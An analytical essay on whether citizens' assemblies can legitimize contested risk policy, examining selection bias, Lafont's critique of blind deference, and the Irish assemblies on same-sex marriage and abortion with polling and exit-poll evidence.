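# Citizens' assemblies as a way to legitimize contested risk policy

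## What a citizens' assembly is and how it might win consent

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually between 40 and 200, chosen by lottery to resemble the population. The members hear evidence on a public question, discuss it over several sessions and vote on recommendations. Assemblies are one type of deliberative mini-public. Other types include citizens' juries, which are smaller and shorter, and deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, brief them and have them discuss the issue, then survey them again and report how their opinions changed. The participants don't write joint recommendations.

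Selection by lottery, or sortition, goes back to ancient Athens. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) dates its modern revival to the 2010s. The OECD counted 733 lottery-based processes held between 1986 and October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method. Governments have used them when parties were deadlocked, when the harm from a problem was decades away, and when politicians had a personal stake in the answer, such as the rules for their own election.

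An assembly of a hundred people can directly change only those people's minds. For a policy to gain wider consent, the assembly must also influence the millions who did not take part, and most of the disagreement about assemblies is over how it could do that.

### How an assembly runs

The commissioning body, typically a legislature, agency or city council, pays for the assembly, sets its question and receives its report. According to Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, it often has an outside organization or an independent secretariat run the process, presumably to keep party politics out. The wording of the question matters. In 2004 the government of British Columbia, in Canada, asked an assembly to assess how the province elected its legislature and either recommend no change or propose an alternative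 for a referendum. If a government asks only how to carry out a policy, the assembly's answer won't address whether to carry it out, and opponents of the policy will notice.

Selection then takes two steps, described in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025). Organizers send thousands of invitations, and the people who accept form a pool. Organizers then draw the panel at random from this pool, subject to quotas. The quotas for a panel of 100 in Wisconsin might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college degree. This method, called stratified selection, corrects for differences in how readily people accept, but only on the traits that have a quota.

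Suppose that half the population trusts the government, and that this half is three times as likely as the other half to accept an invitation on government letterhead.

| | Trust the government | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share who accept | 6% | 2% |
| People in the pool | 300 | 100 |
| Expected seats on a panel of 100 | 75 | 25 |

If organizers balance the panel by age, sex, region and education, and trust is unrelated to all four, the panel will match the census on every trait they publish but still have three trusting members for each distrustful one. In practice, trust probably varies with education, so the quotas would correct some of the skew. Organizers could also add a quota for trust and take 50 people from each side. This would fix the proportions, but the 50 distrustful members would still come from the 2 percent of distrustful people who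 said yes, and they may not think much like the other 98 percent. For a policy about a hazard, the trait most likely to matter is how people feel about the hazard or the authority in charge of it, which no census records.

People also drop out between selection and the first session. Assos and colleagues studied 25 assemblies, 22 Canadian and three American, and found higher dropout among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. Organizers keep alternates, but have to pick them before they know who will fail to turn up.

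In a symposium on *Open Democracy*, by the Yale theorist Hélène Landemore, the political scientist Christopher Achen called mini-publics "highly unrepresentative." The book argues for giving lottery-chosen bodies much of the power that parliaments now hold. Landemore conceded in reply that few of those invited accept, and mentioned compulsory service, on the model of jury duty, as one remedy. Her main defense was that elected chambers overrepresent wealthy, urban, educated men far more. That is a fair answer if the alternative to an assembly is a parliament deciding alone. It is a weaker answer to an outsider who wants to know whether people like her took part, because an assembly, unlike a parliament, is presented as a sample of the public.

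Panel members study the issue before they decide. In British Columbia, they met every other weekend for three months of lectures and study, returned to their districts for three months of public hearings to ask what people wanted, and then met every other weekend for another three months to decide. In Oregon's much shorter Citizens' Initiative Review, 24 voters take five days to examine a measure on the state ballot. They hear from the campaigns on both sides and then question neutral witnesses of their choosing. In 2014, to save money, the organizers cut the panel to 20 people and three and a half days, and dropped the neutral witnesses. On a technical subject that would be a serious loss, because members would have to judge between two advocates with nobody else to ask.

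Much of the discussion takes place in small groups, where a trained facilitator tries to keep confident members from dominating. Landemore says that richer and better-educated members may still have more influence in some assemblies, though she points to research on deliberative polls that found no such effect.

Drafting goes best when members settle what they care about before they compare options. The British Columbia members ranked the values an electoral system should serve, including fairness and proportionality, before choosing one. More than 90 percent backed the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. In Oregon, the whole panel writes a list of key findings, then splits into supporters and opponents. Each side drafts its arguments and criticizes the other's wording. The state prints the resulting one-page statement in the pamphlet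 it mails to every registered household.

Uptake is what the authorities then do with the report, and the commissioning body is usually free to decide this for itself. Landemore cites an OECD finding that in 81 percent of 55 cases public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations. The OECD had counted more than 600 cases by then, so the figure covers fewer than one in ten, quite possibly those whose organizers had good results to report. An authority that accepts half of the recommendations can also choose the ones it already wanted, and accepting them is much easier than carrying them out.

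### What makes a risk policy contested

Risk policies, such as where to bury nuclear waste or how fast to cut emissions, deal with hazards whose size or likelihood people can only estimate. Many risk policies attract little notice because most people are content to leave them to specialists. Warren and Gastil attribute this to shared interests. Nearly everyone wants safety and good health, so citizens can rely on earthquake engineers without understanding their work, as long as they believe the profession weeds out incompetent and compromised members.

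A risk policy becomes contested when that arrangement breaks down. People may doubt that the specialists are independent, as some do over vaccines. The burdens may fall on one town, or on people who drive to work, while the benefits spread across the country. Or the underlying disagreement may be about how much danger to accept for how much gain, which scientific training can't settle. These problems tend to occur together. Someone who resents the burden of a policy, for example, often comes to doubt the science behind it too. The result is often an expert-favored policy, one that most relevant specialists recommend and a large part of the public resists.

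The best-known successes of citizens' assemblies involve moral questions rather than technical risks. DemocracyNext lists same-sex marriage and abortion first among its examples, and Kyi and colleagues also begin with Ireland's assemblies on those subjects. Experts could tell members what the law said and how other countries handled the matter, but members were as qualified as the experts to judge the main moral question. On a technical risk, members depend on expert witnesses for the substance of the question. If the wider public already distrusts people like those witnesses, it may distrust the assembly too.

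Ethan Leib, a law professor who took part in the symposium on Landemore's book, suggests, however, from the experience of juries that lay people may do better with tightly structured questions of fact, or with single issues, than with open-ended policy. A narrow question about one risk might therefore suit an assembly better than a broad one about the future of energy. That would improve the answer but would not by itself make people outside the assembly believe it.

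### Rightful, or only regarded as rightful

"Legitimacy" has two meanings in this literature, and writers switch between them without saying so. Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a decision or procedure as rightful, and surveys can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision is in fact rightful by some stated standard, whatever people think. Either can exist without the other. A government that controls the press may persuade nearly everyone that a rigged process was fair, and a fair process may produce a decision that most people reject because they never heard how it was made.

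The consent a worried minister wants is mostly a matter of perceived legitimacy. But a good survey result does not answer the objection that the public should not have gone along. Lafont (2020) argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that only arguments can settle a normative question, not the perceptions of citizens or political scientists.

### Four routes from the room to the wider public

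Voters might follow the assembly's judgment, which can be called the guidance route. Nobody has time to study every question on a ballot, and most people take cues from parties, campaigners or friends. In 2012 the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed that people who would otherwise stay passive on an issue could take their cue from a mini-public, and Warren and Gastil later developed the idea under the name "trusted information proxies". They argue that legislators and lobbyists know a great deal but reason toward conclusions they already hold, while uncommitted citizens have less of a stake in any conclusion but know little. An assembly gives uncommitted citizens the knowledge they lack. Voters outside the assembly then only have to judge whether its members are people like them and whether they did the work.

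If voters use the assembly as a guide, many should have heard of it before they vote, and support should rise with knowledge of the assembly even among those who know little about the policy. British Columbia fits fairly well. Surveys at the time of the 2005 referendum found that most voters knew little about the single transferable vote, and that the more they knew about the assembly, the more likely they were to vote yes. The proposal won 57.7 percent, just short of the required 60 percent. When the province voted again in 2009, after the assembly had faded from memory, support fell to 39 percent. Warren and Gastil take the fall as confirmation. It is suggestive, but four years had passed and the campaign was different. The people who learned about the assembly in 2005 may also have been more open to reform already.

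A cleaner test comes from Oregon, where a panel voted 21 to 3 in 2010 against a popular measure on mandatory minimum sentences. In an online survey experiment, about two-thirds of voters who had not seen the panel's one-page guide supported the measure, compared with 40 percent of those who had read it. Voters still passed the measure, which suggests that such a guide can fail simply because too few people read it.

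The cover route needs no public awareness, because it works on politicians who would like to act, or would not mind acting, but fear the reaction. The assembly lets them say that ordinary people asked for it. Achen reads the Irish abortion case this way, as a successful effort to let an assembly take the blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore accepts much of this description but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the assembly mattered if politicians could not have done what they wanted without it. Both may be right, since an assembly can help timid legislators act without persuading any voters. If cover was at work, a long deadlock would end soon after the report, and politicians who had avoided the subject would cite the assembly as their reason, though public opinion might not change. If ministers had already drafted the bill, cover is a poor explanation.

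An assembly might also win consent by improving the policy. On this redesign route, members notice that a tax falls hardest on people with no bus service, or that a town will accept a waste site only if it can later withdraw, and they rewrite the proposal to address the problem. Warren and Gastil observe that lottery-chosen members can bring in perspectives that elected bodies tend to lack, and Landemore expects that proposals from such a group will be closer to what the population wants and so easier for it to accept. Evidence of redesign would be differences between the officials' draft and the final policy on the points that opponents had complained about. The sharpest test would be to show people both versions without saying where either came from. If redesign is what wins consent, they should prefer the new version even if they have never heard of the assembly.

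The fair-procedure route concerns people who still dislike the result. Political scientists call their acceptance of a decision "losers' consent", and elections depend on it. An assembly might earn it by showing that people without careers to protect heard all sides. A survey study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people were more likely to accept an assembly's outcome when they saw its members as like themselves, even allowing for whether they liked the outcome. Evidence that this route works has to come from losers, because winners will call almost any procedure fair. If it does work, opponents should accept the decision more readily than they would have accepted the same decision from parliament alone, and should be slower to campaign for its repeal. Distrust of the process can easily block this route. Warren and Gastil note that even juries lose credibility when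 the public doubts how the court picked them or what evidence it let them hear.

A referendum victory alone doesn't show which of these routes won consent, or whether the policy was popular from the start.

### The charge of blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks a democracy loses more than it gains from the guidance route, even where it succeeds. In her view, citizens govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws that bind them as their own, which requires them to exchange reasons with one another, so a procedure that lets them skip that exchange undermines their self-government.

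*Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont 2017) gives the fullest version of the argument. It examines two claims that admirers make about assemblies: that they filter raw opinion into considered judgment, and that they mirror the people. If filtering opinion justifies giving assemblies power, it is hard to see why the members should be a random sample. A panel of specialists might judge a complex subject better, and so might a panel that left out citizens with a known bias, as courts do with juries. It is also hard to see why the public should vote in elections if its unfiltered opinion deserves no special hearing. If mirroring the people is the justification, the problem is that the members become less like the public as they deliberate. By the last day they have studied the subject for weeks and many have changed their minds, which was the purpose of the exercise.

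The members who lose an assembly's vote heard the same evidence as the majority and deliberated just as long, but came to the opposite conclusion. A citizen at home cannot tell which side she would have joined. Lafont says she can sensibly follow Oxfam on poverty if she shares its values, but cannot also follow the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the reverse. An assembly includes people who think like each of these organizations.

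Lafont calls what the public would be doing blind deference, which she defines narrowly in the 2020 article. A person defers blindly, in the political sense, if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made herself with the relevant information. The model case is choosing among candidates by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about the subject does not defer blindly if she follows somebody who shares her aims. Good reason to think the assembly will get the answer right is not enough to avoid blind deference, because an answer that is right by other people's values may be one she could never endorse. Lafont imagines a recommendation that would have won 65 percent of a referendum if people had voted on their own views, but wins 80 percent because passive voters followed the assembly, so that the losing side faces a majority that looks far more solid than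 it is.

Warren and Gastil had already answered this before either paper appeared, arguing that trusting is itself a judgment. A voter who checks that the members had no conflict of interest and did the work is still using her own judgment, and in British Columbia anyone who wanted to check further could read all the materials. The theorist Robert Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, adds that no law will ever have endorsement if that means anything like complete consensus, and that people can reasonably take account of others' conclusions in many ways without following them blindly.

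Lafont is not persuaded by the appeal to trust, because a person can freely and carefully choose to follow somebody whose decisions might go either way. But she makes a concession to Goodin that seems to weaken her argument more than she allows. He describes a citizen who defers to majorities because, under certain conditions, majority rule can be shown mathematically to give each person her own way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen does not defer blindly, because she has a reason to expect the majority to align with her. Something similar holds for an assembly. Take a voter with no settled view and no reason to think herself unusual. If the panel mirrors the population and 90 percent of it ended on one side, she can estimate that she would have had about a 90 percent chance of ending there too if she had taken part. If only 52 percent ended on that side, she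 learns almost nothing about where she would have ended. Lafont's claim that anything short of unanimity gives the citizen no more reason to side with the majority than with the minority looks too strong for this voter.

It is not too strong for everyone. A devout opponent of abortion knows that she differs from most members on the value at stake, so the overall figure is the wrong one for her. She needs to know how members who started with her view ended up, and why. Oregon's page gives her some of that information because it includes arguments from both sides, unlike a bare recommendation. The nine-in-ten chance also depends on the panel mirroring the public accurately, which the skew in who accepts an invitation can prevent. If three-quarters of the panel trusted the government on the first day, a distrustful voter should heavily discount the panel's verdict.

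Landemore, answering other critics, argues that a system built on lottery-chosen bodies needs referendums to be legitimate. This meets part of the objection, since a few dozen people can't be said to have usurped the public's place if they only propose and everyone decides. Lafont sees a dilemma in this arrangement. If voters follow the assembly without examining its reasons, they defer blindly, and if they ignore it, they vote on raw opinion and the deliberation is wasted. But voters can also look at the question again and be persuaded, and Lafont's own proposal allows for this. She wants minorities to be able to cite an assembly's findings as evidence that informed people came round to their view, so that the majority has to reconsider.

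The objection therefore applies most strongly to the guidance route, and there mainly to voters who copy a divided assembly without looking at its reasons. It hardly applies to redesign, because a fairer policy can be defended to the people it binds by pointing to what it contains, which is the kind of defense Lafont asks for. It doesn't apply to the cover route as long as elected politicians take the decision, argue for it in their own names and can lose their seats over it. It does apply when they announce that the people have spoken and refuse to discuss the matter further. For fair procedure, the answer depends on what the losers are asked to do. Lafont regards deference to a majority of the whole electorate as no less blind than deference to a majority of an assembly, so if she objected to losers obeying the law while they keep arguing against it, she would have to object to elections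 too. She objects to asking them to stop arguing.

These arguments concern normative legitimacy, so no survey could refute them, but Lafont also makes a prediction that cases can test. She writes that informing a panel while bypassing everyone else only delays settling an issue and leaves room for manipulation, backlash and resentment. Her example is the death penalty. She thinks no demagogue could easily bring it back in Europe, because most Europeans have settled views against it, but that the issue remains open to exploitation in the United States, where most people do not. If she is right, a policy that became law through an assembly with little public argument should be easier to overturn than one that followed a long public campaign.

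## Ireland: same-sex marriage and abortion, 2012 to 2018

Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, so when an assembly recommends a constitutional change and the government takes it up, every voter can vote against it. Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and repealed a constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, both times after an assembly had recommended the change. Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland* notes that advocates of citizens' assemblies now cite the Irish process more than almost any other.

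The polling only weakly supports the inference they often draw, that the assemblies changed public opinion. It fits better with the view that public opinion had already shifted and that the assemblies persuaded politicians it was safe to follow.

### The Constitutional Convention and the marriage vote

The first of the two bodies, the Convention on the Constitution, met from December 2012 to February 2014. Its 100 members were 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, Tom Arnold. According to an official note on the Citizens' Assembly website (2023), it gave each topic one weekend, except for the electoral system, which took two. On Saturday members heard experts and campaign groups and talked at round tables. Staff drafted a ballot paper that night, and on Sunday morning members debated its wording and voted before one o'clock. According to the note, this schedule left little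 time for detail.

Seventy-nine percent of members voted to let same-sex couples marry, and 19 percent voted against. If nearly all 100 members voted, at least about 46 of the 66 citizens must have voted in favor, even if every politician did too. Most members also wanted a clause requiring parliament to legislate, rather than one merely permitting it.

The government held a referendum on same-sex marriage on May 22, 2015, and 62.1 percent voted Yes. The government told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that no constitutional convention's proposal had ever before led to a change in the constitution (Oireachtas, 2015).

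The same day, voters rejected a second Convention proposal, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, so the Convention's backing was not enough to carry a proposal. One could argue that voters still took guidance from the Convention, since it had backed this proposal by only 50 percent to 47, and so narrow a vote gives an outsider little reason to follow it. That would explain the difference between the results if voters knew the margins, but I doubt many did. A simpler explanation is that most people liked the idea of same-sex marriage and disliked the idea of younger presidential candidates.

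Jane Suiter, who studied both assemblies, makes a stronger claim for them in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums* (2018). She reports that in both 2015 and 2018, voters familiar with the assembly voted differently from those who were not, and that close to 90 percent felt they understood the issues. The comparison figure, from an earlier referendum on children's rights, is 47 percent, but it covers only No voters. Confused voters tend to vote No, so the gap is weak evidence of what the assemblies added.

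### What became of the other proposals

The Convention made 38 recommendations by the official count, at least 18 of which needed a constitutional change. The Oireachtas (2016) record shows that the government accepted six of those but had put only two to voters by the time it left office. The resolution that created the Convention had promised a reply to each report within four months. The last replies came in January 2016, almost two years after the final meeting.

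politicalreform.ie's *Outcome of the Irish Constitutional Convention* (2015), a table by political scientists who followed the process, sets the members' support for each recommendation beside the government's response. There is little sign that strong support helped.

| Proposal | Support in the Convention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Give citizens a say in nominating presidential candidates | 94% | Government rejected it |
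| At least five seats in every constituency | 86% | Government rejected it |
| Let citizens initiate laws and referendums | 83% | Government rejected it |
| Same-sex marriage | 79% | Referendum, passed |
| Voting age of 16 | 52% | Government accepted it in 2013 but held no referendum |
| Lower minimum age for presidential candidates | 50% | Referendum, failed |

The three popular proposals that the government turned down would all have reduced the large parties' control over who stands for president, how seats are shared out or what parliament debates. The presidential-age proposal threatened no one, but it had the least support of all the recommendations, and politicalreform.ie's *The government continues to slight the work of the Constitutional Convention* (2015) called the decision to put it to a vote a puzzle. Politicalreform.ie's *Final report card on the government's reactions to the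 Irish Constitutional Convention* (2016) found that the government had accepted seven recommendations, or 17 percent, rejected seven and left 41 percent for a later government.

The government cherry-picked from the Convention's proposals and put only a few to voters, which affects how to read the success of the marriage referendum. A proposal to rewrite the constitution's clause on women's duties in the home had 88 percent support in the Convention, but it went to a task force. Voters rejected a version of it in 2024.

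### Abortion: a deadlock among politicians

In 1983, 66.9 percent of voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which added an article to the constitution protecting the right to life of the unborn, with due regard to "the equal right to life of the mother" (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). Abortion was already a crime under an 1861 act, but campaigners wanted the amendment because they feared that Irish judges would one day legalize abortion, as the US Supreme Court had done in 1973.

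In 1992, in the case of a 14-year-old who was pregnant after a rape, the Supreme Court held that the amendment allowed abortion where the woman's life was at risk, including from suicide. Voters rejected government proposals to rule out suicide as a ground, first in 1992 and then in 2002. Parliament did not pass a law to apply the judgment until 2013. By then Savita Halappanavar had died during a pregnancy, in circumstances which suggested that the amendment had influenced her doctors. Even the very narrow 2013 law split the main governing party, Fine Gael, and some of its members of parliament left to found a rival party.

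Public opinion on abortion had been growing more liberal all this time. Cunningham, O'Malley and Quinlan (2025), in *Campaigns, Mobilisation, and Composition Effects in the 2018 Irish Abortion Referendum*, collect surveys that asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (a total ban) to 10 (abortion freely available to any woman who wants one). In 2002, about a third chose 0 to 2 and 23 percent chose 8 to 10. By 2016, those shares were 15 percent and 35 percent.

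Before the 2016 election, Fine Gael promised to send the question to a citizens' assembly. Its leader, Enda Kenny, had noted that the Convention made the debate over same-sex marriage less heated, according to The Irish Times' *The Citizens' Assembly*, and critics accused him of stalling. After the election, Fine Gael needed the support of independents to govern, and at least one of them, Katherine Zappone, made a referendum on the amendment a condition of joining the government.

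### How the assembly reached its votes

The new body had 99 citizens, no politicians, and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. It considered abortion first, over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017, and later took up climate change and three other subjects. Recruiters from the polling company Red C went door to door, filling quotas for sex, age, social class and region. They turned away anyone who had campaigned on abortion or planned to.

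Laffoy described the program to an Oireachtas committee (2017). Members heard 25 experts on law, medicine and ethics, 17 campaigning or representative groups, and recordings of six women whose pregnancies the amendment had affected. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions, and members discussed a random sample. Laffoy had planned four weekends and added a fifth so that members would not have to settle the ballot paper and vote on it in half a day, as the Convention had done.

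They voted in stages, with each ballot depending on the last. In the first, 87 percent voted against keeping the article as it was. In the second, 56 percent wanted to replace or amend it rather than simply delete it. In the third, 57 percent chose a replacement that would explicitly authorize parliament to make law on abortion. In the fourth, on when abortion should be legal, majorities accepted all 12 specific grounds, from 72 percent for socioeconomic reasons to 99 percent for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life. In the same ballot, 64 percent voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, for which the assembly recommended a 12-week limit. Hot Press' *Citizens Assembly delivers verdict on 8th* reports that 88 members voted.

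Two of these results surprised people, and both seem to have come from what members learned. Opponents of a ban would normally vote to delete it, but a barrister, Brian Murray, explained that deletion would not necessarily lead to a more liberal law. Laffoy thought his paper was the most important one members received. Observers had also expected the assembly to allow abortion only after rape or incest, or where the fetus could not survive. A law lecturer, Tom O'Malley, told members that a rape case took 645 days on average to reach court, so a woman who had to prove rape would give birth long before a verdict. The Irish Times attributes the liberal outcome to such difficulties in running a narrower system.

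This is a good example of members redesigning a policy, but the redesign can't be why the public consented. The members chose abortion on request up to 12 weeks because they thought it would work, yet only 52 percent of voters interviewed on referendum day agreed with it. Of the same voters, 73 percent agreed with abortion after rape or incest, and 71 percent agreed with it in cases of fatal abnormality.

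### Was the panel balanced?

Opponents of abortion attacked the assembly as soon as the results were out. Mattie McGrath, an independent member of parliament, said that nobody could go on pretending it was democratic. William Binchy, a law professor, called it useless as a guide to public opinion. Others complained that 99 people were too few and that 11 counties had no member. *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, a report by the British anti-abortion group SPUC, singled out two witnesses. One was from BPAS, which provides abortions in Britain, and the other was from the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organization that supports abortion rights.

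Laffoy said she had chosen the witnesses for expertise and impartiality, except on ethics, where she had invited a speaker for each side. The 17 groups came from both sides, and the assembly published every paper. The six women had made different decisions about their pregnancies, but Laffoy said all six felt the amendment had affected them. She also said that Red C had recruited the members by the standard method and that the panel was as representative as 99 people could be.

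The point about counties is weak, since Red C had a quota for region and even a fair lottery for 99 seats would miss some small counties. The complaint about opinions is much stronger, and the best evidence for it comes from researchers who admired the assembly. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) draws on surveys of the members at every weekend, although the organizers did not allow questions about abortion until the third. On the Saturday of that weekend, 89 members replied, of whom 55 wanted to change the constitutional position on abortion, 25 were undecided and 8 (9 percent) wanted to keep it. In a national telephone poll at about the same time, 23 percent said they would vote against repeal.

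The skew was probably there from the start, although two weekends of evidence may have converted some conservatives. On the first day, the researchers asked a broader question, whether the constitution in its current form should change. Only 5 percent of members disagreed, compared with 22 percent of the public. Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives, who knew what the subject would be and saw the tone of the press coverage, declined to take part. Red C had no quota for opinion on abortion to correct this.

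By the last Sunday, 75 of 87 members wanted change, 4 were undecided and 5 were opposed. Most of the movement came from previously undecided members, and members without a university degree moved more than graduates. Members may have been persuaded by what they heard or may have drifted toward an obvious majority, and the researchers say their data can't show which.

A rough calculation shows how much the skew could have mattered. In the national proportion, about 20 of the 88 voting members would have been declared opponents, instead of 8. Suppose 12 more opponents had replaced 12 randomly chosen members and never changed their minds. The vote against keeping the article would have fallen from 87 percent to about 75, and the vote for abortion without restriction from 64 percent to about 55. Both would still have passed, but a nervous parliament would have found 55 percent easier to ignore.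 The calculation leaves out any effect the additional opponents might have had on other members' views.

Binchy was wrong to dismiss the assembly as a guide, because it correctly indicated that the public wanted change, but it overstated how far the public had gone. Among the members, 87 percent voted to change the constitutional article, compared with 66.4 percent of voters in the referendum. On unrestricted access, 64 percent of members were in favour, while 52 percent of voters agreed with abortion on request. Defenders of the assembly compare the members' 64 percent with the 66.4 percent Yes vote, although the referendum was about the constitutional article. The Irish Times called the members uncannily representative on that basis, and Involve's *The Citizens' Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018), from a British charity that runs such assemblies, makes the same comparison.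 Voters did know what law the government planned to pass, so the Yes vote was partly a verdict on that too.

### From the report to the referendum

The Convention had sent its reports to parliament and waited for the government to reply. Under the assembly's founding resolution, its report on abortion went to a special committee of both houses, which had to bring its own conclusions back for debate. This made the report much harder to shelve. The committee began public hearings in September 2017 and finished in December. It broadly agreed with the assembly but, according to Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*, wanted the article repealed without replacement. The government followed the assembly's preference for a new clause giving parliament explicit power to legislate.

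The lower house passed the referendum bill by 110 votes to 32. On May 25, 2018, 66.4 percent of voters approved the change, on a turnout of 64 percent. The vote came 11 months after the assembly delivered its report and 35 years after the amendment.

### What voters knew, and when they decided

The best evidence on voters is an exit poll for the state broadcaster, RTÉ, which McShane (2018) reports in full in *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll*. Interviewers spoke to 3,779 people at 175 polling stations. They used three versions of the questionnaire, so most questions went to only about a third of the sample.

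Of the 1,264 voters who were asked in one version whether they had heard of the Citizens' Assembly, 830, or 66 percent, had. That is high for a body of this kind, and it meets the first condition for the guidance route. By McShane's counts, 72 percent of those who had heard of it voted Yes, compared with 65 percent of those who had not. Voters under 25 were the least likely to have heard of it, at 48 percent, yet 88 percent of them voted Yes.

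People who knew of the assembly tended to trust it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 830 voters who had heard of it gave it an average of 6.50, while all 1,264 voters gave "most politicians" 4.20. Part of this gap may arise because the two averages cover different groups, and those who had heard of the assembly may follow politics more closely and think better of politicians. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the 830 could have trusted politicians as much as the assembly only if the other 434 had given politicians an average score below zero.

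On another version of the questionnaire, 1,268 voters reported when they had made up their minds. Three-quarters said they had always known how they would vote. Another 8 percent said they decided after the Halappanavar case became public, and 12 percent during the referendum campaign. Only 1 percent, about a dozen people, said they decided after the assembly's recommendations, and another 1 percent named the parliamentary committee.

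These answers shouldn't be taken too literally. People can easily say they always knew, and they remember their past opinions badly. In the same group, 17 percent said they had changed their minds about how to vote during the campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the 12 percent who said they decided then. Voters could also give only one answer, so a woman who changed her mind because a canvasser told her about the assembly would probably have named the campaign.

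Even on a generous reading, the assembly played a limited role in the outcome. Among Yes voters, 13 percent said they decided during the assembly, the committee or the campaign. If all of them had voted No instead, Yes would still have won with about 58 percent.

### The link between knowledge and voting Yes

Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *The Death of Conservative Ireland*, used the same poll to look for an effect that voters might not report themselves. Interviewers had read out three statements about the assembly: that randomly selected citizens discussed abortion there (true), that only citizens in favor of repeal took part (false), and that experts informed the discussion (true). The researchers tested whether the number of correct answers a voter gave predicted a Yes vote, after adjusting for age, sex, class, education, work, religion, church attendance, party and the voter's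 own opinion on abortion.

The researchers used logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance of a Yes vote divided by the chance of a No vote. Each correct answer added 0.347 to the natural logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.41. That estimate leaves out people who didn't answer all three questions. When the researchers included them and counted a missing answer as wrong, the increase in the logarithm fell to 0.179. The two estimates give the following results for a voter who would have had an even chance of voting Yes with no correct answers.

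| Correct answers | Chance of voting Yes (0.347 per answer) | Chance of voting Yes (0.179 per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 54% |
| 2 | 67% | 59% |
| 3 | 74% | 63% |

The effect is smaller for people who already lean firmly one way. On the higher estimate, one more correct answer takes a voter from 90 percent to 93. The estimate is also imprecise, because the model is based on 771 people. For a voter who starts at an even chance, the 95 percent confidence interval after one more correct answer runs from about 52 percent to 65.

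Elkink and colleagues conclude that the assembly contributed to the result, but the regression doesn't show that knowing about the assembly caused anyone to vote Yes. The obvious alternative explanation is general political knowledge. People who follow the news will know more about both the assembly and the referendum, and Irish voters who don't understand a proposal tend to vote No. The researchers could not adjust for political knowledge or satisfaction with the government, because those questions were in a different version of the questionnaire, put to different people.

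Cause could also run the other way, since someone who already wanted repeal had good reason to read about an assembly that had just recommended it. And one of the three statements measures opinion as much as knowledge. Among voters who had heard of the assembly, 21 percent of No voters believed that only supporters of repeal had sat on it, compared with 11 percent of Yes voters. Voters who thought the panel was rigged therefore got lower knowledge scores, which would link low scores to voting No even if the assembly had influenced nobody.

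Trust in the assembly had no measurable effect on the vote once the model included other factors. This is awkward for the guidance route, which depends on trust. In the raw figures, Yes voters gave the assembly 6.90 for trust and No voters 5.44, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. However, the model adjusted for opinion on abortion, which could hide a real effect. If the assembly changed people's opinions on abortion and their votes followed, its influence would appear in the model as an effect of opinion. So it matters whether opinion on abortion changed after the assembly met.

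### The case that opinion had already changed

Average opinion on abortion hardly moved. Cunningham and colleagues compare exit polls from the general election of February 2016, months before the assembly first met, and from the referendum. The mean position on a scale from 0 to 10 was 6.07 in the first poll and 6.10 in the second. The average hides some opposing shifts, as voters under 25 became more liberal and those over 65 more conservative. But it should have changed more if the assembly had won over the country.

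Involve argues that the public did catch up with the assembly. It cites a poll from May 2017, just after the members voted, in which only 23 percent favored legal abortion in all circumstances. That wording goes well beyond anything on the ballot in 2018, since it sets no time limit. Farrell and colleagues used a national poll on repeal itself, taken a few weeks before the assembly's final votes. Of the people who took a side, 62 percent favored repeal. The referendum result was only about four points higher, so the undecided seem to have split in roughly the same way.

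Religion and age explain far more of the vote than anything to do with the assembly. Elkink and colleagues found that 38 percent of weekly churchgoers voted Yes, compared with 83 percent of everyone else. Yes won 87 percent of voters under 25 and 30 percent of those over 75. Weekly attendance at mass had fallen from 90 percent in 1973 to 30 percent in the exit poll. Ireland had changed so much over those 45 years that voters didn't need an assembly of 99 people to change their minds.

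Although polls already showed a majority, politicians still turned to an assembly, probably because they had learned to distrust polls on this kind of question. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that polls before Irish referendums have overstated the Yes vote by nine points on average. In 1986 a proposal to legalize divorce started with a strong lead and lost after opponents warned that it would impoverish women. A politician who saw 62 percent for repeal in 2017 could easily imagine that lead disappearing too.

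Support for change grew as assembly members spent five weekends listening to both sides, an effect that a poll could not have shown. The skew in the panel makes this weaker evidence than it looked, but few politicians can have known about the skew in 2017. Cunningham and colleagues describe a sense that the assembly had shown politicians they could back reform without political suicide, and report that even some avowedly anti-abortion members of parliament came to support the committee's conclusions. David Farrell, a co-author of both the survey of members and the exit-poll study, told The Irish Times that the assembly had been invaluable in showing the political class how liberal the public had become.

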